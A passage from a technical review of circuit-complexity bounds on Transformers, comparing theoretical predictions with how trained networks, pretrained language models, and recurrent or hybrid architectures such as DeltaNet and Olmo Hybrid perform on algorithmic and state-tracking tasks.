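Altabaa and colleagues note that "hard" predictions tended to be right much more often than "easy" ones. Across all seven theories, 34 of 40 "hard" predictions (85%) and 47 of 83 "easy" ones (57%) were correct. Part of this gap comes from the mix of tasks, since 11 of the 19 proved hard. A random "hard" prediction would be right 58% of the time and a random "easy" one 42%, so both kinds did better than chance.

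The scores are only rough measurements. Altabaa and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which the theories disagree, and some tasks are closely related (three on induction, four on brackets and two on paths), so the networks will tend to succeed or fail on them together. The one-task gap between C-RASP and star-free languages therefore means little. TC0's failure to beat the constant rule is more informative, because it comes from labelling 17 of the 19 tasks easy.

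### What the scores imply about upper bounds

TC0 is a large class, which makes it a safe upper bound but a poor predictor of what Transformers learn. Of the 17 tasks that TC0 does not exclude, the networks learned 8 at n = 256. This doesn't contradict the TC0 theorem, which implies nothing about whether a network will learn those tasks, but it does show that a task being in TC0 is not good evidence that a Transformer can do it. A tighter bound would help only in part, since Transformers can express solutions to several of the tasks the networks did not learn, such as finding an edge on a list.

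The results don't contradict the AC0 theorem either, because it concerns unique hard attention and the trained networks used softmax. But it is a poor guide to what softmax networks learn. The trained networks learned MAJORITY, which is hard under the theorem, and did not learn induction with two or three hops, which is easy under it.

C-RASP has a different kind of support, because labeling a task "easy" means that somebody has an explicit solution. Six of the seven easy tasks were learnable in distribution, and the seventh, DYCK-1, was learnable on the length test. Training can apparently find counting programs. This fits the networks of Bhattamishra and colleagues, whose attention heads had learned to average evenly.

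C-RASP's "hard" labels are less well supported than their score of 10 out of 12 suggests. On PARITY, edge finding and both path tasks, the networks failed either at very small sizes or only when the data was presented in one way. On addition, and on lookup followed by AND or OR, they improved with more training data. For induction with two and three hops, the published proof does not cover the alphabet used in the experiment. For the remaining tasks, DYCK-2 without a depth limit and lookup followed by parity, the experiment provides no separate evidence about why the networks failed.

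A score alone doesn't show whether a failure comes from a limit on what Transformers can express or on what this training finds. An intervention can show this, as it did with the list of edges. Extra labelling during training turned failure into success there without any change to the architecture, so the failure did not come from a lack of expressive power. Altabaa and colleagues ran this kind of check on only one of their 19 tasks, so the cause of failure on most of the others is still inferred.

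## Observations of pretrained language models

The small Transformers in the controlled experiments each trained on only one kind of task. Pretrained language models have many more layers and weights, learned from enormous amounts of varied text, and mostly did not train on the test tasks. These differences could hide the limits that the theory predicts or add failures that it doesn't. Outside researchers cannot change a commercial model's architecture or training data, so they vary the input length, the prompt, and whether the model may reason before it answers.

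### Seventeen tasks without reasoning

Altabaa and colleagues gave 17 of their 19 tasks to GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They left out the two tasks with hidden bits, because a model can find the hidden positions only from many labelled examples. Each prompt described the task in words, showed three solved examples of size 12 and then gave the test input. Sizes ran from 8 to 128, with 128 test inputs at each size. They switched reasoning off because the bounds concern a single pass through the network. They counted a task as easy if any one model reached 90% at size 128.

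The models passed only the tasks that required detecting a single item: a 0 or a 1 in a string, or an edge in a list. On MAJORITY and lookup by position, they had some success with short inputs but failed on longer ones.

Small networks trained from scratch had the opposite results on these last three tasks. They learned MAJORITY and lookup by position but not edge finding. The language models succeeded at edge finding even though they read the query after the list, the order in which the small networks failed. This supports the earlier conclusion that the small networks' failure came from training.

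The table compares the theories' predictions with these outcomes:

| Theory | Tasks labelled "hard" | "Easy" and correct | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 12 | 1 of 5 | 12 of 17 |
| Star-free | 11 | 1 of 6 | 11 of 17 |
| AC0 | 6 | 2 of 11 | 8 of 17 |
| BAPO | 6 | 2 of 11 | 8 of 17 |
| TC0 and MPC | 2 | 2 of 15 | 4 of 17 |
| Always "hard" | 17 | – | 15 of 17 |

Only two tasks were solved, so the test can barely distinguish between the theories. Labeling every task hard scores better than any theory, and a theory's score depends almost entirely on how many tasks it labels hard. Average sensitivity applies to only seven of these tasks and was right on two of them, while labeling all seven hard would have been right on six.

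Some of the tasks also did not strictly test a single forward pass. In the bracket task, a model had to list the legal next symbols after every prefix, and it wrote these lists one token at a time, so it could read what it had already written. A sequence of 128 pairs required 257 lists, and one mistake made the whole answer wrong, so failure may reflect the length and format of the answer more than difficulty with nesting.

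### Lookup and counting depend on the prompt

An earlier test gave a different result on lookup by position. Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) introduced the BAPO theory in *Lost in Transmission*. They conjecture that trained language models can pass only a small, constant amount of information from one part of the input to the next, even though the architecture allows more. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a smaller model from each family on inputs of about 6, 50, 100 and 200 items, with 100 inputs per size.

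Three of the main tasks are easy under BAPO: looking up an item by position, checking whether two lists are identical, and checking whether a list contains the negative of a given number. Most models did well on these at every size. The other three are hard: MAJORITY, finding a path in a graph, and checking whether a list contains two numbers that add up to zero with a given third number. At size 200, no model did better than guessing on any of them.

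The two studies got different results on lookup because they formatted the lists differently. Altabaa and colleagues showed a plain sequence such as "e h f a d d d h" and asked for the symbol at position 4, counting from 0. Schnabel and colleagues wrote the position next to every value, so a model could search for the number 4 and read the value beside it. Without these labels, the model has to work out which symbol is the fifth. The small trained networks could do this because their input started with the list and each position had its own query token. In a language model's prompt, the list comes after instructions and examples, so the fifth symbol may be the 300th token. Language models therefore seem to fail at counting positions, and none of the circuit bounds predicts this failure.

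The MAJORITY inputs differed too. Schnabel and colleagues made every input as close to a tie as possible, so a string of 201 bits had 101 of one kind and 100 of the other. Altabaa and colleagues drew bits at random, but their 90% threshold was also strict, because about 7% of random 128-bit strings are exact ties. A model that fails either test cannot count exactly in one pass, but it could still be good at estimating proportions.

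BAPO also applied to more natural material. Schnabel and colleagues asked models to find the one negative review among positive hotel reviews, which resembles lookup, and to decide whether most reviews in a set were positive. They also asked for the final value of a variable after a chain of Python assignments, which is a form of path finding. Models were much more accurate at finding the negative review than at the other two tasks.

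But a task that needs only a small flow of information can still be hard for a language model. PARITY is easy under BAPO, yet all five models that Altabaa and colleagues tested failed it. In the earlier study, by Schnabel and colleagues, models did poorly at checking whether two sets overlap when each set was written as a string of bits, which required comparing the strings position by position. They also ran a version that lists each set's members as numbers, to show that position encodings were the likely cause. They suspect that the way models represent numbers also made it harder to find a number's negative.

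### Copying and retrieval before and after fine-tuning

Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, tested ten tasks that involve only finding or copying symbols. In six of them, the network returns the left or right neighbour of a symbol's first, last or only occurrence. For example, in the string "a b c b d", the right neighbour of the first b is c, and the right neighbour of the last b is d. In the remaining four tasks, the network copies a string forwards or backwards, with or without repeated symbols.

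All ten tasks are in AC0, so the circuit classes do not distinguish between them. C-RASP with position information does, because it has programs for the six tasks that involve unique symbols or first occurrences but none for the tasks that involve last occurrences or copying strings with repeats. Under the theory of Huang and colleagues, a network should generalise to longer inputs on those six tasks, and direction should make no difference.

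The pretrained models did not follow this pattern. Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 and 32 billion) were tested on strings of 10 to 50 letters and digits, separated by spaces so that each was its own token. Every model was better at finding the neighbour to the right than to the left, and at copying forwards than backwards. The models copied strings with repeats forwards almost perfectly, although no C-RASP program exists for this task. They did badly at finding the neighbour of a first occurrence, although a program exists for it.

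Length explains part of the mismatch, since 50 symbols is short for these models. When Veitsman and colleagues had them copy randomised Latin filler text of about 500 tokens, the models made small errors in otherwise plausible copies. The errors began almost exclusively at ambiguous tokens, which are followed by different words in different places. In "red blue red green", for example, knowing that the previous word is "red" does not determine the next one. Filler text repeats its words often, so some of this pattern would arise by chance. The models perfectly copied passages from recent research papers, where meaning helps to resolve the ambiguity.

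The researchers then fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters on each task, using inputs of up to 100 symbols, and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200. It was perfect on the six tasks that have C-RASP programs and less accurate on the other four. The difference between left and right largely disappeared. C-RASP with positions therefore correctly predicted the outcome on all ten tasks, much better than it did for prompted models. The result comes from one fairly old model, and Veitsman and colleagues counted only runs whose training loss reached zero. They leave open whether length generalisation still matters for models that have trained on very long inputs.

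They also traced the left-right difference to two kinds of attention head. Both find the earlier occurrence of the current symbol, but an induction head reads the symbol after it and an anti-induction head reads the symbol before it. Disabling the induction heads ruined forward copying and barely affected backward copying, while disabling the anti-induction heads did the reverse. The anti-induction heads were weaker in the pretrained models, and fine-tuning on backward copying strengthened them. The architecture supports both directions equally well, so the preference for rightward retrieval must come from training, probably because ordinary text contains far more patterns that continue forwards.

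### Tracking a changing state

The hardest problems for a fixed number of layers require tracking a state that changes with every input, like the order of five objects as someone shuffles them. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) explains that a network needs another layer for each update unless it can combine several updates into one, as in the doubling scheme for rearrangements.

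Some language models do learn to combine updates. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) finds two methods in models that learned to compute the result of a list of rearrangements. One is close to the doubling scheme. The other first works out whether the total number of swaps is even or odd, which the network can do without tracking the objects because every rearrangement takes either an even or an odd number of swaps. For three objects, this cuts the possible arrangements from six to three. The network then finds the right one by a process like doubling.

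The evidence comes from activation patching. A researcher runs the model on a list and on a corrupted version of it, then copies an internal vector from the original run into the corrupted one. If this restores the correct answer, the vector carried the information the corruption destroyed. When a model uses the even-odd shortcut, patching some vectors restores accuracy completely, while patching others restores it only halfway on average, because some corruptions change whether the total number of swaps is even and others do not.

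The shortcut amounts to computing PARITY, which small Transformers often fail to learn. These models learned it on lists of limited length, which does not require a rule that works at every length. For five objects, the shortcut does not make the problem easier in theory, because it remains one of the hardest in NC1 even if every rearrangement in the list takes an even number of swaps.

Pretrained models often fail at state tracking even when they have many more layers than the task should need. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* cites work by Lepori and colleagues in which Gemma 2 9B, a model with 42 layers, made errors on two-step inferences. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers, on Python sessions in which 64 commands rearrange five variables. Doubling would take six steps for 64 commands, but the model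 learned to track the variables only when the training sessions displayed their values often. Training in the edge-finding experiment likewise succeeded only with labels on intermediate steps.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts such problems into four levels of difficulty:

- **Retrieval:** each variable receives a value once and keeps it.
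- **Aperiodic:** new values can overwrite old ones. This level corresponds to the star-free languages.
- **Soluble:** variables can affect one another in limited ways. PARITY belongs here, and so does shuffling up to four objects.
- **Finite:** any state tracking with finitely many states, which corresponds to the regular languages and includes shuffling five objects.

The five models that Altabaa and colleagues tested failed PARITY, which is at the soluble level. Every problem at that level is in TC0, so the TC0 bound cannot explain the failure.

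### With reasoning switched on

The one-pass bounds do not apply to language models that use chain of thought, and models improve greatly with it. With medium reasoning effort, GPT-5 solved most of the settings that Altabaa and colleagues tested, up to size 128. The exceptions were brackets, binary addition, and retrieving three bits and combining them with AND. The researchers attribute the bracket failures mostly to the answer format. Between 3% and 25% of responses, depending on the format, ran out of tokens and counted as wrong.

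In *Reasoning about Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) measured how many reasoning tokens such tasks take. They gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the three hard tasks from the BAPO study at sizes from 5 to 101, with 500 inputs per size. With reasoning off for GPT-5.2 or at its 128-token minimum for Gemini, accuracy quickly fell to chance. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect at every effort level, and its token count grew roughly in proportion to the input. Gemini used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens for MAJORITY at size 101 and still got only about 75% right on the larger inputs. On tasks that are easy under BAPO, such as comparing two lists, token use was far lower and often levelled off.

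The researchers also turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and asked it to reason in its visible answer within a fixed number of words. Budgets of 50 and 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy. With 200 words, the model was almost perfect at size 101 on path finding and the task of finding two numbers that cancel a third. On MAJORITY, it often did not count step by step, or jumped to a wrong total.

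This growth agrees with a theorem in the same paper that any BAPO with constant bandwidth needs a number of reasoning tokens at least proportional to the input length on these three tasks. But BAPO is only a model of information flow, and nobody has proved that Transformers obey its limits. A one-layer Transformer can solve MAJORITY with no reasoning tokens, so the theorem does not hold for all Transformers, though it may describe how current language models behave. I think there could also be a simpler explanation, that the models count or search item by item because the text they learned from does.

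Reasoning does not remove every failure. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) reports tests on logic problems that need 4 to 32 steps of deduction, with 30 problems at each depth. Without reasoning, GPT-4o was close to guessing by depth 8 and DeepSeek-V3.1 by depth 20. Four reasoning models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-R1, lasted longer but also declined with depth. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these problems by reinforcement learning still got 40% right at depth 28, and Qwen3.5-397B was the only larger model to match it. Bounds on a single forward pass don't apply to models that reason at length, so their decline must have other causes, such as errors that accumulate over many steps.

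Switching reasoning off does not guarantee a clean test of one pass either, because prompts that forbid reasoning can still allow different amounts of computation. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that many frontier models do better at arithmetic when irrelevant filler, the numbers from 1 to 100, comes before the answer. The gains were largest for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus, while GLM-5 did not improve significantly on either of its tasks. GPT-5.5 multiplied four-digit numbers correctly 98.5% of the time without filler and 100% of the time with it. This effect is consistent with London and Kanade's theorem about pause tokens, since extra tokens give a network more room for parallel work.

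Researchers studying closed models also depend on what the provider reveals. Tomlinson and colleagues left out Claude because its interface neither reported the number of reasoning tokens used nor allowed reasoning to be turned off. A model with access to tools can also count the 1s in a string exactly by running code, in which case its success is not evidence about attention.

### Which failures the one-pass bounds explain

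Altabaa and colleagues gave language models 17 tasks, of which only the two path tasks lie outside TC0, assuming standard conjectures. The models failed both path tasks in one pass, and GPT-5 solved both with reasoning, as we would expect from the bound. But the models also failed 13 tasks inside TC0, so failing in one pass and succeeding with reasoning is weak evidence that a task lies outside the class.

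The TC0 theorem also does not predict failure at 128 points in particular. Depth could still matter at that size, because a language model's attention covers only earlier text. The model can process an edge using only the edges listed before it, but the next edge on the path may come later in the list. The network then cannot double the length of every known path in each layer, as it can with rearrangements.

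PARITY is in TC0, and average sensitivity explains pretrained models' failure on it better than a limit on expressive power does. The models' errors in copying repetitive text are consistent with the predictions of C-RASP with positions, and in this case fine-tuning results independently support the explanation.

Failures on MAJORITY and on lookup in an unnumbered list need another explanation, since small softmax networks learn both tasks. The training data may be a cause, because predicting ordinary text rarely requires counting hundreds of symbols exactly in a single step. Tokenisation and the position of the list within a long prompt may also contribute. Testing a finished model cannot separate these causes. Fine-tuning the same model on MAJORITY, as Veitsman and colleagues did for copying, would show whether the ability is missing only because pretraining never taught it.

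## Whether the theory has guided architecture design and empirical research

The bounds explain only some of the failures of trained Transformers, but they could still help researchers decide what to build or test. The clearest attempts to do this concern state tracking. No Transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the shuffling problem at every length unless TC0 equals NC1, and several research groups responded to this limit by bringing back recurrent layers.

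### State-space models under the same ceiling

State-space models, such as S4 and Mamba, are recurrent networks that can train in parallel. Each layer keeps a state h and updates it at every position i with the rule

h(i) = A(i) · h(i − 1) + B(i) · x(i),

where x(i) is the layer's input and A(i) and B(i) are matrices. A network that updates a state at every step might seem better suited to state tracking than a Transformer. But Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved that S4 and Mamba also stay inside uniform TC0 with logarithmic precision.

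The state h(i) can be written as a sum with one term for each position j up to i. Each term is B(j) · x(j) multiplied by all the matrices A that come after position j. TC0 circuits can add n numbers, so they can compute h(i) if they can also compute these matrix products. In S4, A is the same at every position, so the products are powers of one matrix. In Mamba, A is diagonal, so each diagonal entry of a product is a product of ordinary numbers. TC0 circuits can compute both. Products of arbitrary matrices are harder, because each rearrangement of five objects can be written as a 5 × 5 matrix, and multiplying those matrices solves the shuffling problem.

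The proof also indicates that a model can get past the ceiling if A is a full matrix that depends on the input. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal built such a variant, IDS4, and compared it with a Transformer, S4, Mamba and a simple recurrent network. The main task was to track the combined effect of a sequence of rearrangements of five objects, using only the 60 rearrangements that take an even number of swaps. Two control tasks also had 60 possible states, but both are in TC0. One was addition modulo 60, and the other combined even-swap rearrangements of four objects with counting modulo 5. For each sequence length, the researchers recorded the smallest number of layers that reached 90% accuracy.

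One layer was enough for IDS4 and the simple recurrent network at every length tested. The Transformer, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew, as the TC0 bound predicts for the main task. But they also needed more layers as the sequences grew in the four-object control task, where the bound does not predict it. The authors suggest that these networks either cannot express a constant-depth solution to the control task or cannot learn one. The growth in depth is therefore weak evidence that the gap between TC0 and NC1 limited the networks on five objects.

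The paper also connects the shuffling problem to chess. If each move gives only the starting and target squares, a sequence of 12 moves can swap two pieces without changing the rest of the board. Following a game in this notation is therefore as hard as tracking shuffled objects. Standard notation, which also names the piece, may be easier. Format also matters in stories about people who exchange things, and one existing test of the ability to follow such stories uses a format that avoids the hard case. Whether a Transformer can do a practical task can thus depend on the task's format.

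### Recurrent layers that can track state

Training with full matrices takes too much computation, so researchers have since looked for matrices that need less but can still track a state. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, began with PARITY, the task of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s. A network can solve it with a state h that is a single number starting at 0. The network keeps h when it reads a 0 and replaces h with 1 − h when it reads a 1. On 1011, h becomes 1, 1, 0, 1, and the final 1 means that the number of 1s is odd.

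This rule multiplies h by −1, but Mamba and most similar networks restrict their multipliers to between 0 and 1. With a positive multiplier, a long run of 1s moves the state in one direction until it settles or reaches the largest number the network can represent. After that, the network cannot distinguish runs of even and odd length. Grazzi and colleagues proved that this happens in every such network with fixed precision. The theorem also covers networks with full matrices whose eigenvalues (the factors by which a matrix stretches its special directions) are all real and nonnegative.

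The remedy is a small change to the formula. In DeltaNet, one of these recurrent designs, the matrix is I − β·k·kᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and k is a vector of length 1. Setting β to 0 leaves the state unchanged, β = 1 erases the state's component along k, and β = 2 reverses that component. If the state has two entries and k = (1, −1)/√2, β = 2 swaps the entries. The original DeltaNet keeps β below 1, so Grazzi and colleagues doubled it, which allows values close to 2.

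They trained networks on PARITY with strings of up to 40 bits and tested them on strings of up to 256. Diagonal networks such as Mamba did no better than random guessing with only positive multipliers, but scored perfectly when negative ones were allowed. On ordinary language modelling, modified models with up to 1.3 billion parameters performed about as well as the originals, and the modified DeltaNet predicted code and mathematical text better.

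One DeltaNet update can swap only two objects, but rearranging five can take four swaps. *DeltaProduct* (Siems, Carstensen et al., 2025) therefore lets the network make several updates per symbol. With m updates, a single layer can track rearrangements of up to m + 1 objects. For three objects, one layer with two updates learned the task, whereas DeltaNet needed three layers. Networks with more updates also stayed accurate further beyond the training length of 128. The running time of the recurrent step grows in proportion to m, so a designer can trade speed for state tracking. *DeltaProduct* also reports better language modelling than with DeltaNet.

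RWKV-7 and PD-SSM, two other designs from 2025, also use non-diagonal matrices. They can still train in parallel, rather than strictly one symbol at a time, by multiplying their matrices in pairs. The number of rounds this takes grows like log n, so the designs give up constant depth.

### PARITY as an engineering question

The TC0 bound gives an engineer no reason to avoid training a Transformer on PARITY, because PARITY is in TC0 and some softmax Transformer recognises it. Yet the Transformers that Altabaa and colleagues trained scored close to chance on eight-bit strings.

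The bound is no help in choosing a replacement either. The proof of Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal covers diagonal networks whatever the sign of their multipliers, so both versions of Mamba are in TC0:

| Network | Inside TC0 | PARITY after training |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | Close to guessing at 8 bits |
| Mamba-style network, positive multipliers only | Yes | Guessing at 40 to 256 bits |
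| The same with negative multipliers | Yes | Perfect up to 256 bits |

The useful advice came from a different kind of theory, a study of what one recurrent layer can do with numbers of fixed length, which identified the cause of the failure and the change that would remove it. With O(log n) bits, a positive multiplier of 1 lets the network count the 1s, but its output step must then decide whether a large number is even, which Grazzi and colleagues point out is hard to learn. The TC0 bound does not distinguish this kind of solution from one that simply alternates between two values.

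### Olmo Hybrid: a theorem, a model and an ablation

Altabaa and colleagues say that theory can direct research towards promising new architectures, and cite *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) as their example. Hybrid models combine recurrent layers with attention layers. Developers had already built several, partly because recurrent layers need much less memory when a model generates text. Merrill, Li and colleagues asked whether hybrids can also compute more.

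They defined a task called state-based recall. The input is a list of bits, five pointers to positions in the list and a sequence of swaps between pointers. The network must return the bit at the first pointer's position after all the swaps. Suppose the list is 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 and the first three pointers are a = 4, b = 1 and c = 6. Swapping a with c and then a with b makes a = 1, so the answer is the first bit, 1. Without the swaps it would be the fourth bit, 0. The same problem arises when a program swaps variables and then uses one of them to index a list.

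A recurrent network cannot solve this task at every length, because its fixed-size state cannot store an arbitrarily long list. A Transformer cannot track the swaps at every length unless TC0 equals NC1. A hybrid can solve the task by tracking the pointers in recurrent layers and then looking up the bit with attention. Merrill, Li and colleagues also proved that hybrids with polynomially many padding tokens can recognise every language in uniform NC1, while Transformers with the same padding can recognise only languages in TC0.

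Small networks trained on these tasks behaved as predicted. The hybrid was almost perfect at state-based recall, while the Transformer and the purely recurrent network got worse as the inputs grew. When the researchers removed the negative eigenvalues, the hybrid's accuracy at 128 swaps fell to 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the training data included intermediate states, so the experiment does not show that a hybrid would learn the method from final answers alone.

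They then trained Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on up to 6 trillion tokens. It closely follows an existing Transformer, Olmo 3 7B, but three of every four layers are recurrent. These layers use Gated DeltaNet, a version of DeltaNet that can also let its state decay, with negative eigenvalues allowed. Olmo Hybrid matched the Transformer's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after 49% fewer training tokens. On the RULER benchmark with 64,000-token documents, Olmo Hybrid scored 76.9 and the Transformer scored 70.9 when both used the same method for extending their context. Olmo Hybrid scored 85.0 with another method.

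However, after the final stage of fine-tuning, Olmo Hybrid scored lower than Olmo 3 on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition (10.1 against 23.5). Merrill, Li and colleagues expect that fine-tuning data adapted to the hybrid would help, because they had reused most of the Transformer's recipe.

They also trained models of seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, to find which parts of the design mattered. The table gives the results for the largest size as the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of the test answers, so lower is better:

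| Model at the 1-billion scale | State tracking beyond TC0 | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | No | 0.682 |
| Hybrid with Mamba-2 layers | No | 0.698 |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet, no negative eigenvalues | Unknown | 0.667 |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet, negative eigenvalues | Yes | 0.669 |

Mamba-2 layers did worse than Gated DeltaNet layers at every size, as one would expect if expressive power helps. But negative eigenvalues, which were essential in the synthetic tasks, made almost no difference here. The hybrid with them did better than the hybrid without them at four of the seven sizes and worse at the other three, including the two largest. Merrill, Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may conflict with their explanation and that Gated DeltaNet may help for some other reason. They add that nobody knows whether Gated DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues can already solve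 some problems beyond Transformers.

Qwen3-Next, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear also combine attention with Gated DeltaNet layers or a variant of them, but they leave out negative eigenvalues, the change that follows most directly from the theory. The theory may have helped to justify hybrids, but it does not seem to have led these developers to make that change.

### Why expressive power might save training data

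Merrill, Li and colleagues use a simple model of language modelling to explain why a better method for tracking swapped pointers could improve scores on a general knowledge test. They assume that text contains a huge number of separate small tasks, some far more common than others, and that a network learns each one after seeing enough examples. If the network can express a task, a small part of the network can solve it for all inputs. Otherwise the network needs something closer to a lookup table, which takes more examples to learn. In this model, a more expressive network therefore learns more tasks from the same data.

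Their measurements fit this account in one respect. In scaling laws, which describe how the loss falls with more parameters and data, the data coefficient was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the Transformer. Extra data helped both at about the same rate. From these fits, the researchers project that a hybrid needs 1.3 times less data than a Transformer at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times less at 70 billion.

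But many different assumptions would produce the same gap. If the hybrid can express every task, the paper's formula gives this gap when the Transformer cannot express about 4% of tasks and needs a thousand times as many examples for each of them, or when the figures are 8% and a hundred times. Nobody has counted such tasks in real text, and Merrill, Li and colleagues warn against relying on the model's exact numbers.

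### What recurrence improves in ordinary text

In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) ran Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid on the same texts and compared the probability each gave to every token, to find the source of the advantage. The hybrid's advantage was largest on content words, such as nouns and verbs, where it gave the correct word about 4% more probability on average, compared with about 2.4% for grammatical words such as "the" and "of". The advantage almost disappeared when the text repeated a long phrase from earlier, which attention can copy.

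The results on brackets fit this division too. In all seven kinds of text, including prose, Python and HTML, the hybrid's advantage was larger on opening brackets than on closing ones. An opening bracket begins something new, while the earlier text determines which closing bracket must follow. In controlled tests, the hybrid was better at remembering which person had which attribute, and the Transformer was better at closing brackets.

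Li and Merrill suggest that recurrent layers help a model keep track of what a document is about. This is a plausible use of a state, but the TC0 bound concerns a different one. In their test of attributes, each person receives one attribute and keeps it, so the model only has to retrieve a fact. A Transformer can do this with attention, so the hybrid's advantage on this test cannot be explained by the task lying outside TC0. Li and Merrill propose new benchmarks in which people and objects appear over time and their relations change, which would be closer to both real text and the theory.

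### Arguments about using the bounds in experiments

The theory has clearly influenced which tasks researchers study. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* studies the problem of tracking rearranged objects because every other state-tracking problem of the same kind can be converted into it. A result about how networks solve this problem may therefore help explain how they solve the others.

In *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers*, Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar (2026) modelled a curriculum as a tree in which a student has mastered a concept if they have mastered at least two of its three prerequisites. The network receives only the student's mastery of the basic skills at the bottom and must decide whether the student has mastered the concept at the top. This problem is in NC1, and nobody knows whether it is in TC0.

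The answer depends on which basic skills a student has mastered, as well as how many. If a student has mastered four of nine in the pattern 110 110 000, two of the three groups have a majority, so the answer is yes. With 111 100 000, the student has also mastered four, but only one group has a majority, so the answer is no. Four-layer Transformers got 79.7% right with 27 basic skills and 68.4% with 729. A network given only the number of mastered skills scored 80.0% and 68.3%, so the Transformers had apparently learned to do little more than count.

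The bound motivated the experiment but does not explain the result, because three layers should be enough for 27 skills, one for each level of the tree. When the researchers also trained on the correct answers for the smaller subtrees, accuracy became almost perfect for trees of three and four levels, so the obstacle at those sizes had been training rather than expressive power.

Altabaa and colleagues argue that Transformers are often limited by what they can learn rather than what they can express, and that the main gap is the lack of a broad theory of learning. By contrast, Merrill, Li and colleagues argue that developers should choose an architecture that can express as many natural problems as possible, provided it still trains well at scale, and leave the rest to the optimiser. Their results support this only in part, since their small networks needed intermediate states in the training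 data. Even so, the argument is a reason to prefer the more expressive of two designs that use the same amount of compute.

Altabaa and colleagues also object that a large enough network can memorise the answers to any task of fixed length. Merrill, Li and colleagues reply that if Transformers have no short solution to a task, they should still need more parameters or data to learn it. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports a finding that fits this reply, that Transformers that learn to combine rearrangements of five objects seem to learn largely separate solutions for each sequence length. But the paper finds the same pattern on simpler tasks, so the difficulty of the rearrangement task may not be the cause.

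The bounds also depend on assumptions that an engineer may not share. Rounding after every addition reduces a softmax Transformer from TC0 to AC0, and Altabaa and colleagues point out that changing such assumptions can reverse a result. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal defend logarithmic precision because numbers of fixed length cannot represent an even average over a long enough input. Less precision can only weaken a network, so a proof that it cannot do something still holds, but a construction showing that it can do something may stop working.

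Olmo Hybrid shows how much numerical precision can matter in practice. After fine-tuning, its scores dropped sharply unless the researchers switched off a software optimisation. Storing the recurrent state in 32 bits instead of 16 also restored most of the lost performance. The researchers suspect that rounding errors build up as the state passes from one token to the next. Attention has no such running state, and a theorem that assumes O(log n) bits of precision does not predict the problem.

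The most serious complaint about upper bounds alone is that they are loose, so an "easy" label often means only that nobody has ruled the task out. Altabaa and colleagues found that "hard" predictions came true much more often, so they are more useful for planning. But a correct prediction can still mislead an engineer about the remedy. An engineer might respond to C-RASP's correct "hard" label for edge finding by designing a new architecture, but changing the order and labelling of the training data was enough.

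Merrill, Li and colleagues avoid part of this problem by pairing a bound on one architecture with a construction for another. State-based recall is a good test because there is a specific reason for the Transformer to fail and an explicit method for the hybrid to succeed. The argument for reasoning tokens is similar, since the bound applies to a single pass and an explicit construction uses a long chain of thought to exceed it. This gives a theoretical reason to let models reason on sequential problems, though reasoning also helps with tasks such as PARITY that are already in TC0.

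### What would count as a success

A convincing success for the theory would be a prediction about input sizes used in practice, made before the experiment, that leads to a design change. The change should then improve results on tasks other than the synthetic one that motivated it.

Olmo Hybrid comes closest to showing that theory led to a design change that improved results on ordinary text, but no single part of it fully shows this. Its use of negative eigenvalues came from theory and had the predicted effect on synthetic tasks with 128 updates, but made no consistent difference on ordinary text. Replacing attention layers with recurrent ones improved results on ordinary text, but developers had other reasons to try it, and the comparison with Gated DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues leaves the role of expressive power unclear.

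A newer design may provide better evidence. *M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a recurrent layer with a non-linear update, which tracked states perfectly at lengths beyond those in training. 7-billion-parameter hybrids with this layer had a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) 0.4 to 0.5 points lower than equivalent Gated DeltaNet hybrids. Replacing a single recurrent layer in an existing hybrid with the new one gave a comparable gain. But the new layer differs from Gated DeltaNet in more than its ability to track states, so the improvement could come from something else.

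To settle the matter, researchers could train two large models that differ only in whether they allow negative eigenvalues. Before training, they would predict which programs or documents should show a difference and at how many state changes it should begin. Merrill, Li and colleagues made this comparison only up to 1 billion parameters and only on average scores, where a benefit limited to long chains of updates could easily go unnoticed.
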